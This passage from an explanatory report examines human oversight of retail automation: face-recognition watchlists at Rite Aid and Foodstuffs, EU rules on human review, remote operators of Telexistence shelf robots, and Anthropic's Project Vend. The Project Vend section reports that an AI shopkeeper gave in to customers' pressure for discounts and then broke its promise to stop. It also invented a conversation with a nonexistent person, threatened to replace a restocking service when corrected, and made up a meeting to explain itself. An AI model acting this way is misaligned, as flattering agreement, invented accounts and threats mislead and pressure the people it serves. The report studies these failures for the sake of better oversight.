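| Two, and the second catches half of the first one's false matches | 16 | 5 | 24% |
| Two whose mistakes are unrelated | 16 | 1 | 6% |

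The last row is probably too optimistic, because the false alerts that get past the first employee tend to be the ones where the faces look alike, and these will fool the second employee too. An employee who hears a colleague say "that's him" before looking at the picture has the same problem as the Amazon reviewer whose screen shows someone else's answer.

Raising the threshold can reduce mistaken approaches as much as adding an employee. Suppose a stricter setting detects only 80 percent of listed people but wrongly flags just 0.02 percent of everyone else. The software produces 16 true alerts and 20 false ones, which a single employee with the same skill reduces to about 15 and 2. Only 12 percent of approaches are now mistaken, but the shop misses two more of the people it was looking for.

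A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because each added photograph is another that an innocent shopper might resemble. If the chance of a false match is 1 in 100,000 for each photograph, a list of 100 wrongly flags about 0.1 percent of shoppers. A list of 10,000 wrongly flags about 9.5 percent, or about 9,500 false alerts in 100,000 visits. The longer list brings more true alerts only if the people added to it come to that shop.

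### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid used face recognition from at least 2012 until 2020. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, accused it of failing to take reasonable steps to protect shoppers from false matches. Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations, and the FTC never had to prove them in court because the case was settled. VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years* quotes the company describing the system as a pilot in a limited number of shops, while the FTC puts the number in the hundreds.

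The FTC alleges that Rite Aid told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and that the watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people. Employees took the photographs from security video or with their phones. Many were blurry or dark, although a supplier had warned that an entry without a good photograph was not useful. Rite Aid's first supplier expressly refused to vouch for the software's accuracy, and Rite Aid did not ask whether anyone had tested it.

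When Rite Aid's software found a match, employees received an alert on a company phone. Most entries on the list carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Rite Aid's alerts combined the first two by giving employees a guess at the shopper's identity together with advice on what to do. An employee who doubted the match had to disregard an instruction, which probably made automation bias worse.

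Employees also lacked the information that would have exposed the worst errors. In May 2020 staff in the Bronx, New York, uploaded a photograph that produced more than 1,000 alerts over several months. These made up nearly 5 percent of all alerts in the system, and 99 percent of the photograph's alerts came from the Los Angeles area. An employee there who received one could not tell that hundreds of other people had matched the same picture. Anyone at head office who counted alerts per photograph could have spotted the problem within days. Another photograph produced over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 shops from New York to Seattle.

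According to the FTC, Rite Aid's training focused on using the website and adding people to the list, and covered false matches briefly or not at all. The company later changed to software that let employees report a "bad match", and required them to do so. But the FTC alleges that the company did nothing to make sure they did, and had no working procedure for tracking false matches. An employee could correctly dismiss an alert in one shop while the photograph that triggered it stayed in the system and caused the same mistake in another.

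The FTC says that employees followed shoppers, searched them, accused them in front of their families and made them leave without their medicines. It alleges that Black, Asian, Latino and women shoppers were especially likely to be treated this way. *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, a summary of the complaint by the law firm Manatt, describes two cases. In one, employees searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In the other, the software matched a Black woman to a photograph that employees described as showing a white woman with blonde hair. Employees should have been able to dismiss that alert by glancing at the photograph, so the software's mistake alone does not explain what happened to her.

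### What the order would require

In February 2024, a federal court entered the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* against Rite Aid, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order bans the company from using face recognition in its shops or online for five years and requires it to delete the photographs and any software it derived from them.

The rest of the order governs any system that Rite Aid might later use to watch shoppers by their faces, voices or other physical traits. It applies "notwithstanding any assistance by a human being", so the company could not escape it by putting an employee in the loop. Several of the conditions concern the employees who handle alerts:

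- Rite Aid must train them at least once a year to judge whether a match is wrong, and teach them about automation bias.
- It must record, for every alert, whether it judged the match to be wrong and what employees did about it.
- At least once a month it must look for photographs linked to two or more wrong matches and remove them.
- It must test the system before using it and every year afterwards, in conditions close to those in its shops, including the part that employees play.

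The monthly review would have removed the Bronx photograph from the list within weeks if employees had recorded the first few bad matches. The review uses employees' corrections to protect later shoppers, but it does not retrain the software.

The order also gives shoppers a way to correct the system. Rite Aid would normally have to tell people in writing that it had put them on a watchlist. If employees acted against someone after a match, it would normally have to tell that person what they had done and how it related to the match. It would also have to investigate each complaint. During the years the FTC describes, Rite Aid told employees not to reveal that the system existed, so a shopper whom a guard sent away could hardly dispute the match.

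### The Foodstuffs trial

Foodstuffs North Island tried face recognition in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. New Zealand's privacy commissioner had recommended a trial and monitored it, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*. The analytics firm Scarlatti evaluated the results for the company.

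The supermarkets set the similarity threshold at 90 percent. Two trained employees had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it (RNZ, *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified*, 2025).

The cameras scanned faces almost 226 million times, often scanning the same person more than once. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208, or 69 percent, were confirmed matches. That is far better than the 15 percent in the invented example, but it also shows that a 90 percent threshold does not mean an alert has a 90 percent chance of being right. The other 534 alerts were not necessarily false, since an employee may have been unable to tell or may have had no chance to look.

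On average, each supermarket received an alert about once every three days. At that rate, staff should have time to check each alert properly, but they get little practice.

#### How many people staff wrongly approached

The estimated number of mistakes grew as more people examined the records. When the trial ended, Foodstuffs North Island reported one misidentification and four cases in which staff identified the customer only after speaking to them. Scarlatti later found that staff had approached the wrong person nine times, and in two of those cases had asked the person to leave. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* says that about half of the alerts led to an approach. There were roughly 870 approaches, so about 1 percent were mistakes.

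The commissioner's full report, which Sagen quotes at length in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, estimates that there were up to 13 cases in which staff skipped the two-person check or discovered afterwards that they had the wrong person. In another 104 cases, the notes were too poor to show what had happened. In 31 of these, staff clearly approached someone but did not record whether the person matched.

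Sagen, who opposes the technology, adds these together to get 117 potential failures of the check. That is a fair count of the cases where the records cannot rule out a failure, but not of wronged shoppers, because many of the people in the unclear cases may really have been on the list. If all 117 were mistaken approaches, the error rate would be around 13 percent. The true rate is between 1 percent and that figure, and better notes would have settled it with almost no extra effort.

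Scarlatti blamed all nine of its cases on a failure in the human process. This is true in that staff were supposed to catch the errors, but each error began with the software flagging the wrong person. The commissioner also found that Foodstuffs should have checked for low-quality images before the trial began, and named the failure to do so as one of four factors behind a serious misidentification. RNZ reports that one misidentified shopper, in Rotorua, took the matter to a tribunal.

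Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* reports that the threshold rose from 90 to 92.5 percent after two misidentifications that harmed shoppers, and that no others came to light after the changes. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the period was short and known errors were already rare.

#### Whether it reduced harm

Scarlatti estimated that face recognition cut serious harmful behaviour, such as assault and verbal abuse, by 16 percent in the trial supermarkets. Foodstuffs North Island says this equals about 100 incidents. Around half of the reduction came from staff approaching repeat offenders, and the rest from offenders staying away.

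The estimate comes from a weaker design than Foodstuffs had planned. Sagen, citing the commissioner's report, says that Scarlatti meant to compare the trial supermarkets with others that had no face recognition. The comparison supermarkets gradually lost interest and sent in less data, so the evaluation depended more on how results changed over time. This makes it harder to separate the effect of the cameras from anything else that changed in the same months, including the extra attention managers give to security during a trial.

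The Office of the Privacy Commissioner nevertheless accepted that the system had reduced harmful behaviour, especially serious violence, and found that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. Scarlatti has kept collecting data since then. It estimates that the system reduced serious incidents by 13 percent, or about 369, and shoplifting by 23 percent over the whole period up to July 2026, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). Foodstuffs commissioned this work and has an interest in the result, though the smaller figure for serious incidents suggests that the result is not being inflated.

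The mistaken approaches affect people who threatened nobody, which is easy to overlook when a comparison of 100 prevented incidents with nine mistakes makes the trial look like a clear success. The comparison also leaves out the errors guards make without software. Foodstuffs points out that guards who rely on memory are unreliable. But Scarlatti judged, in the commissioner's report quoted by Sagen, that face recognition most likely makes staff approach the wrong person more often, because they approach more people overall. To measure this, Foodstuffs would also have to record mistaken approaches in supermarkets without the system.

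The Office of the Privacy Commissioner warned that developers had built the software overseas, without enough training data from New Zealand, and the Office said it could not be fully confident about the effect on Māori and Pacific people. It called for human checks to reduce the remaining risk of bias. Shortly after the trial, Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* criticised the company for gathering no evidence on whether the system discriminated by race. A check can protect an individual shopper from a biased match, but nobody will find out whether the software wrongly flags one group more often than another unless someone records these errors and whom they affect.

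### The check in 2026

Foodstuffs has kept using the system, with a threshold of 93 percent, stricter than the 92.5 percent the commissioner recommended. These percentages are on the supplier's own scale, so only a test in the shops could show how many false alerts the extra three points remove.

Two employees must now agree that someone belongs on the watchlist and that the photograph is good enough, and two must agree on each match before anyone responds. If they don't find the faces "reasonably identical", they take no action. Staff may not list anyone under 18. An offender stays on the list for up to two years and an accomplice for three months. Supermarkets do not share their lists with each other, so a photograph of someone banned in Auckland cannot trigger false alerts in Wellington, the way the Bronx photograph did in Los Angeles.

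If a shopper's face doesn't match, the system deletes the image within 60 seconds. If there is an alert, it deletes the image at midnight. Head office receives a record of the alert without the image and keeps that record for three years. Deleting the images protects shoppers' privacy but limits what an auditor can check. An auditor can see from the record whether two employees confirmed a match, but not whether they were right. To check that, the auditor would need the ordinary security video, if the supermarket still had it.

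Employees' corrections improve the watchlist but do not train the software, because Foodstuffs North Island bars its supplier from using shoppers' data for training. Every quarter the company reviews the watchlist and removes entries with poor photographs or too many false matches. Shoppers can ask whether they are on a list and request removal, but employees may grant removal only in limited circumstances.

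### When a human decision counts as human in EU law

A European shop that copied either company would first have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, which gives special protection to data that identifies people by their faces. The shop would therefore need a legal ground for scanning everyone at the door, however carefully its staff checked the alerts.

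Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions, but for specially protected data the only ones are explicit consent and laws that serve a substantial public interest, and both require suitable safeguards.

Whether this right would help Daniel depends partly on how significant his loss is. Having to leave the only pharmacy in town without a prescription is probably significant enough, but having to leave one of six supermarkets in a city arguably isn't.

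Whether Article 22 applies also depends on what the guard does. The EU's data-protection authorities say in their guidance that oversight must be meaningful, not just a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A guard who compares the pictures and is free to ignore the alert would meet this standard. A shop whose guard obeys "Approach and Identify" every time could not rely on his presence to avoid Article 22.

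In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a face-recognition alert could count as the decision if staff nearly always act on it. To show otherwise, a shop would need records of the alerts its staff had rejected, which Rite Aid allegedly did not keep.

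### Article 14 and the second pair of eyes

Under the GDPR, the question is what happened in a particular decision, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design certain systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The business using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

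The Act sets an extra rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a database. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, but not for shops.

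The most important word in the Act's rule is "separately". In the invented example, 10 wrong approaches remained when the second employee merely agreed with the first, but only one remained when the two employees' mistakes were unrelated. Foodstuffs has a similar rule but does not specify that each employee must judge the match alone. A shop could ensure this by sending the alert to two phones and hiding each answer until both employees have replied.

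Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which leaves out most of the AI in shops.

| Retail system | Does Article 14 apply? | Must two people confirm the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras that compare everyone entering with a watchlist | Yes | Yes |
| Software that infers customers' emotions from their faces or voices | Yes | No |
| Software that decides whether a shopper is creditworthy | Yes | No |
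| A face scan that only confirms that a customer is the account holder | No | No |
| Drive-through ordering, clothing recommendations and ordinary service chatbots | Generally no | No |

A commercial version of the robot bartender BRILLO could fall into two of these rows. Article 14 would probably cover its estimates of customers' moods. Whether the article would cover its recognition of returning customers is less clear, because someone who signs up and then steps in front of the robot is arguably taking an active part. Amazon says Just Walk Out follows a shopper with a temporary code rather than looking up who she is, so Article 14 would probably not apply to its reviewers.

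These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them that July. The duties will apply to the systems in the table from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in products already under EU safety rules, such as certain machines, from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. A shop that installs watchlist cameras in 2027 may therefore be able to run them for years without a second person checking the match.

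## Shop and delivery robots with remote operators

The people who help shelf-stocking robots in Tokyo's convenience stores work in Manila, about 3,000 kilometres away. They can see and act only through the robot's cameras and arm, whereas a supermarket guard who gets a face-recognition alert can walk over and look at the shopper. Telexistence, a Tokyo company founded in 2017, makes the robots, and a Philippine company called Astro Robotics employs the operators.

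The robots restock drinks, and their software uses each shop's sales to choose what to restock first. It uses no data about individual customers, so this isn't personalisation. But using the robots still means working out how much automated work one person can supervise, a staffing problem that Amazon and Taobao also face. The robots' remote operators take control only when a robot fails, whereas Presto's agents had to enter every order.

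### One fallen bottle

The robot works in the refrigerated room behind the drinks display. It moves along a track and scans the shelves with several cameras, according to eeNews Europe's *Robot shelf stackers roll out in Japan*. Its control software, called Gordon, identifies drinks that are running low, chooses where to grip the next bottle and plans the arm's path to the shelf. If the arm lets go of a bottle slightly too early, the bottle may topple and roll behind the others.

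Telexistence says the system then switches from automatic to remote control. An operator in Manila puts on a virtual-reality headset, looks at the shelf through the robot's cameras and moves the arm with joysticks. Once the bottle is upright, the operator gives control back to Gordon, which carries on with the next drink. The Robot Report notes that nobody in the shop has to do anything.

By Baum and Laux's test, the operator is on the loop while the robot works normally. The operator is in the loop after a failure that Gordon can't fix, because a dropped bottle stays there until someone moves it. A burst can or a jammed track would presumably still need a person in the shop.

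Shop employees also still do part of the restocking. In the version that the convenience chain FamilyMart plans to introduce from January 2027, employees put delivered drinks onto a storage shelf that tracks stock, and the robot moves the drinks to the display, according to Mynavi News' *ファミマが飲料補充ロボットを2027年1月から本格導入* (2026).

### How often operators take over

eeNews Europe reported in 2022 that the system restocked drinks by itself more than 98 percent of the time. Newer figures come from a 2025 report by Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West. Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines* reproduces its opening, which describes about 60 people in a Manila office monitoring robots in more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson shops. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* gives more of its figures. The robots work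 without help 96 percent of the time, and an operator supervises up to 50 of them. In an eight-hour shift, operators step in about 50 times, for up to five minutes each time.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If 50 robots each need help 4 percent of the time, they need two operators' full attention (50 × 0.04 = 2). An operator who makes 50 five-minute takeovers spends 250 minutes on them, or about half a shift, which at 4 percent is enough for only 13 robots. Staffing gives a similar number: if the 60 operators cover three shifts, about 20 are on duty at once, which is 15 robots each for 300 shops. An operator may sometimes have 50 robots on screen, but that is unlikely to be the normal workload.

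Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore* says only that the robots "falter" about 4 percent of the time, which could also mean that they fail on 4 percent of drinks. That would make the mismatch worse. NVIDIA, which supplies the robot's computer chips, cites an estimate that a busy shop restocks more than 1,000 drinks a day. At that rate, thirteen robots would fail about 170 times in a shift, more than three times the reported number.

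The number of shops with robots is also uncertain. HeadTopics' *ファミリーマートが飲料補充ロボットを本格導入…補充作業を7割削減 2027年1月から* (2026) reports that the companies announced a plan for 300 FamilyMart shops in August 2022, but does not give the number that got a robot. Telexistence could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing its takeovers per 1,000 drinks, but does not appear to have done so.

The takeover rate determines how much work the robot saves. The Robot Report wrote in 2022 that each robot could replace one to three hours of human labour a day. A robot that runs around the clock and needs help 4 percent of the time takes up 58 minutes of an operator's day, so a large part of the work would have moved to Manila. With one five-minute takeover in each of three daily shifts, it would take up only 15 minutes.

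FamilyMart says the new system cut the work of managing and restocking drinks by about 70 percent in its first shops. Mynavi News presents this as a saving for shop employees, so the figure probably leaves out the operators' time, much as Presto's "non-intervention" rate left out its agents. Some of the saving also comes from the new storage shelf, because employees no longer have to sort the stock by product.

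### How many robots one person can handle

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage the fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the usual estimate to Olsen and Goodrich in 2003:

**Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person spends helping it. If a robot works alone for 24 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one operator can handle an estimated 24 ÷ 1 + 1 = 25 robots. While the operator helps one robot, the other 24 keep working, and by the time the operator has helped each of those, the first needs help again.

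A robot that works by itself 96 percent of the time has exactly this ratio. The formula therefore gives 25 robots per operator for Telexistence, half the reported maximum. Even this figure assumes that no two robots need help at the same time.

In practice, two bottles can fall in different shops within seconds of each other. One robot then has to wait while the operator helps the other, and the operator's quiet minutes earlier in the shift don't shorten that wait. The table shows what happens if the robots still average 24 minutes of working alone and 1 minute of help, but both times vary at random.

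| Robots per operator | Share of the shift spent helping | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 47% | 41 seconds |
| 18 | 68% | 1.5 minutes |
| 25 | 88% | 3.5 minutes |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 25 minutes |

With 25 robots, a robot waits three and a half minutes for a one-minute repair. With 50, it waits as long as a full cycle of work and repair takes. To keep waits short, a manager has to accept that operators will spend around half their time without a robot to help.

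*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot-learning paper, estimates from measurements of a single robot that one person helping ten robots would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task. But it warns that these averages put no limit on how many alerts arrive together or how long a robot waits.

The operator also needs time to understand what has gone wrong. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drones, allows 5 seconds for this, on top of the 33 seconds that pilots took to steer a drone by hand. An operator who has just switched from one shop's fridge to another's may need longer. If it takes 30 seconds to find the fallen bottle and see what is blocking it, the interaction time rises from 1 minute to 1.5 minutes, and the fan-out falls from 25 to 17.

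A slow network has much the same effect. If the picture arrives half a second late, the operator has to move the arm in small steps and wait to see the result of each, or risk knocking over the next bottle. A delay that doubles the length of each repair cuts the fan-out to 13.

Experiments have found lower limits than the formula suggests for these robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises a study by Olsen and Wood in which people directed simulated robots in a search task. Adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work that puts the number at eight to twelve. The limit may differ for robots that fetch bottles, since Olsen and Wood suspected that it depends heavily on the task.

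Dividing one person's attention among several robots can also affect the quality of the work. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided either one robot or four at once as they reached for objects on crowded surfaces. Guiding four at once cut the longest possible time for 20 tasks from 100 minutes to 25, but the robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded slightly less often.

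### A robot that cannot wait

Some delivery robots have needed far more constant attention. In 2019 the San Francisco Chronicle reported on Kiwibot, whose small wheeled robots carried meals along the pavements around the University of California's Berkeley campus. Workers in Colombia plotted each robot's route by sending it a new instruction every five to ten seconds. Each worker earned less than $2 an hour and could handle up to three robots. A worker handling three had about two or three seconds for each instruction.

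Kiwibot's operators did part of the robot's normal navigation, whereas Telexistence's operators mostly step in when the robot fails. Both companies could truthfully say that software drives the robot and people assist it, so a customer would have to ask how long each robot can run without human help to learn the difference.

Delays are also more serious on a street than in a shop. A delivery robot that stops halfway across a road may need help within seconds, while a stalled drinks robot leaves a gap on a shelf. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) studied people who remotely helped automated vehicles get past roadworks. The average wait for help rose with the number of requests. Waits were shortest when operators planned a path for the vehicle and longest when they used a method called trajectory guidance, so a company can reduce waiting by changing the controls as well as by hiring more people.

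### What a takeover teaches the robot

When a remote operator uses a robot's arm to recover a product, such as green tea, the system can record the camera images and the arm's movements at each moment. A developer can then train a model to make similar movements when the cameras show a similar scene.

These recordings are valuable because ordinary demonstrations contain few failures. A robot trained only on demonstrations of people placing bottles correctly has not learned what to do with a bottle lying on its side. One small mistake puts it in an unfamiliar position, where it is likely to make a bigger one. Operators take over at these moments, so their recordings show the right action for situations the robot could not handle.

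Developers still have to prepare the recordings carefully before training a model on them. The seconds before a takeover show the robot dropping the bottle, and a model trained to imitate the whole clip would learn to drop it too. The operator may also fumble, or use a slow method that works only because a person is watching.

Telexistence (2025) is using its recordings in a partnership with Physical Intelligence, an AI company in San Francisco. Physical Intelligence trains vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and written instructions and produce robot movements. The companies plan to collect new data from working robots, retrain the model and reinstall it. They aim to fully automate the operators' manual tasks. Telexistence gives fallen drinks inside the display as an example of an error whose correction was hard to automate with existing technology.

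The best evidence that this kind of training works comes from Physical Intelligence's own tests on other tasks. In November 2025 the company reported a method that trains a robot on demonstrations, operators' corrections and the robot's own attempts. The method roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks, but because it combined these kinds of data, the result does not show how much the corrections contributed.

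No published record appears to show takeovers of the drinks robots falling over time. The figures of 98 percent in 2022 and 96 percent in 2025 probably measure different things, so the apparent decline is poor evidence of whether the robots got better or worse.

A more hopeful sign is that the robots FamilyMart will introduce in 2027 can "automatically reposition fallen bottles", according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s FamilyMart to introduce AI-powered drink restocking robots*. If no operator is involved, the robots can now handle the error that Telexistence found hard to automate in 2025. But the article does not mention operators, and a shop employee would see the same thing whether or not an operator was controlling the robot. Counting operator takeovers per 1,000 drinks in the same shops, before and after a software update, would show whether the robots had started handling fallen bottles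 without help. The count would also need to include bottles that nobody picked up.

Even successful training will probably leave people to handle the most unusual failures. Telexistence says that some errors are unpredictable and that recovery can take many forms. Suppose operators make 100 takeovers, of which 80 are common problems that take half a minute each and 20 are one-off problems that take three minutes each. If training removes nine-tenths of the common ones, takeovers fall by 72 percent, to 28, but the operators' work falls only from 100 minutes to 64. The remaining takeovers are also harder, and operators have had less practice on the easy ones.

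### The operators' work and pay

An operator who handles fifty takeovers in a shift puts on the headset about once every ten minutes. Between takeovers, operators have to keep watching robots that mostly need no help, which is tiring and makes it easy to miss a problem that triggers no alert.

Rowel Atienza, a professor of machine learning at the University of the Philippines, told Rest of World that repeatedly entering virtual reality can be exhausting. Holistic News reports his warning that suddenly losing contact with one's surroundings can cause accidents. Outsource Accelerator also mentions cybersickness, a form of motion sickness that headsets can cause. Telexistence advertises controls designed to reduce this sickness during long sessions, but there seems to be no independent test of them.

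Controlling robots remotely can be harder on people who do it all day. DigiconAsia describes Tesla operators who wore headsets and motion-capture suits to control robots for seven-hour shifts, and who reported neck and back pain and severe motion sickness. They earned $25 to $48 an hour, or $175 to $336 a shift. Outsource Accelerator reports that an Astro Robotics operator earns roughly $250 to $315 a month, about the same as a call-centre agent in the Philippines.

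A closer comparison is with people in Japan who also work remotely in convenience stores. Lawson is recruiting people to greet customers from home as an animated character on a screen beside the self-checkouts. Pay starts at 1,280 yen an hour, according to HeadTopics' *「時給1280円～」「在宅勤務」 ローソンが募集する「アバターオペレーター」という謎のお仕事*. At 150 yen to the dollar, a 160-hour month would pay about $1,370, more than four times what the Manila operators earn. Holistic News gives Japan's average minimum wage as nearly $2,400 a month, but that must be too high if Lawson's rate is legal.

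The companies argue that the arrangement helps both Japan and the Philippines. Juan Paolo Villonco, who founded Astro Robotics, says that shelf-stocking workers are hard to find in Japan and expensive to hire. The robots also spare shop employees long periods of lifting in a cold room. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) adds that Filipinos can do the job without moving to Japan, and describes Astro Robotics as training people for more skilled work. These benefits matter, especially to people who would otherwise have to leave their families to earn a living. Operators also have a strong case for better pay, because their work produces training data that can be sold. Telexistence set up a separate service to sell recorded robot movements to other companies.

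Operators may also be training their replacements. Lionel Robert, a robotics professor at the University of Michigan, describes workers who lost their jobs to machines and then had to watch the machines do them, but he expects people to remain necessary. Whether the Manila jobs last depends on whether the number of robots grows faster than each robot's need for help falls. If Telexistence expanded from 300 shops to 3,000, operators' total work would shrink only if each robot needed less than a tenth of the help it needs now.

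The company is also developing a humanoid robot called Astra with Seven-Eleven Japan, which hopes to use it in shops from 2029. A humanoid that does many jobs can fail in many more ways than an arm that moves bottles, so Astra would probably create more work for operators in its first years, at least until it had been trained on enough of their corrections.

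## Project Vend: an AI shopkeeper whose purchases need approval

In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, had Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office while people stocked the shelves. This was nearly the reverse of the arrangement in Tokyo's convenience stores, where robots move the bottles and people step in when something goes wrong.

Anthropic has written two reports about the shop. The first, *Project Vend*, covers about a month of trading, in which the shop lost money. The second, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a longer and more successful phase with newer models, more tools and an AI supervisor. Anthropic's partner on the project was Andon Labs, an AI safety company that later opened a shop and a café with AI managers and human staff.

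### What Claude could do alone

The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. An AI agent, which is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, managed the shop. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius and told it to make a profit.

Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on Slack, a workplace chat service. Claudius could search the web, keep notes and change checkout prices without asking anyone. Andon Labs' staff restocked and inspected the fridge for an hourly fee and answered Claudius's questions for free. In the first phase they also acted as the wholesaler, without making this apparent to Claudius.

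Claudius could choose a product and a supplier, but Anthropic deliberately gave it no payment interface, so that it always had to check with a person before buying. This is an approval gate, a step that an AI agent cannot complete until a person agrees. It is safer than an instruction to ask first, because an agent that fails to ask still cannot spend the money.

By Baum and Laux's test, a person was in the loop for purchases. People were at most on the loop for prices, discounts and promises to customers, because they could read Slack and object, but Claudius didn't have to wait for them.

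Nobody had to approve the prices Claudius promised customers. Suppose it wants to buy ten metal cubes at $60 each and has already promised them to customers for $40 each. An approver who sees only the order sees popular goods at a normal price and doesn't know that the promised price will lose the shop $200. Something similar happened in the first phase, when the steepest fall in the shop's value came from buying a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than they had cost. Anthropic does not describe what information the approvers had. They may also have let bad purchases through on purpose to see how well Claude could run a shop.

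### Correcting Claudius by talking to it

Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk an employee had asked for, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost.

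Discounts were a persistent problem. Claudius gave discount codes to employees who pressed for them, let others use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave some goods away. An employee who argued harder could therefore pay less than a colleague for the same item.

An employee asked why Claudius offered a 25 percent staff discount when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". Claudius praised the point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

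Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, Claudius may have agreed to end the discounts for the same reason it had offered them. It agreed with the employee who objected, and later with the next person who wanted a discount. Memory probably contributed too. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius relied on notes and could easily lose a correction that it failed to write down or look up.

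In a stranger episode, Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would put on a blue blazer and deliver their goods in person. It returned to normal only after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or exactly how it ended.

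Talking to an agent can still help for a while. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes another of its agents, which ran a "Happy Hour", agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and then let him pay with that credit. After someone questioned whether the shop could afford the promotion, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders. Andon Labs found that reminders about profit often corrected an agent's behaviour, but staff or well-meaning customers had to keep repeating them to counter constant requests for favours.

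### Building the correction into the shop

For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius better tools and stricter procedures but did not train a model specially for shopkeeping. The changes improved the system around the model, much as adding the milk to the coffee kiosk's confirmation screen did.

| Problem | Change in the second phase | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius sold goods for less than they had cost | The inventory system always showed the purchase cost | Claudius could see the cost and agree to a lower price anyway |
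| A customer could order something unusual and then not pay | Claudius could send a payment link and collect the money before ordering | It could forget the link or refund the money later |
| Claudius quoted low prices and short delivery times without research | It had to check both before answering | The research could be wrong or out of date |

Anthropic counts the compulsory research among its most effective changes. It made prices higher and waits longer, but made both more realistic. A procedure like this has an advantage over a conversation because it applies to every new request without relying on Claudius's memory of what an employee told it.

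These corrections differ in strength. Showing Claudius the cost only gave it information. The research requirement was an instruction in its prompt, which a model can fail to follow. The missing payment interface prevented Claudius from making purchases itself, even if it ignored its instructions.

Checkout software could create a similar barrier by rejecting any price below cost. This would have stopped Claudius from selling the cubes at a loss. It would also block a sensible half-price sale of sandwiches that expire tonight, so a shop would need a person to approve exceptions.

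### A supervisor with the same weaknesses

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a diagram with Cash at the top, connected by Slack channels to Claudius, human staff and an agent called Clothius that made custom T-shirts and other goods. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back. In one message, Cash required its approval for all financial decisions and ruled out margins under 50 percent. If margin here means profit as a share of the selling price, an item that cost $10 had to sell for at least $20.

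After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic points out that both gave up the revenue entirely. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

These percentages do not show whether the shop became less generous overall, because that depends on the starting numbers. The figures below are invented, except for the rates of change.

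| | Cost before Cash | Cost after Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts of $2 each | 100 × $2 = $200 | 20 × $2 = $40 |
| Free items worth $5 each | 20 × $5 = $100 | 10 × $5 = $50 |
| Refunds of $15 each | 10 × $15 = $150 | 30 × $15 = $450 |
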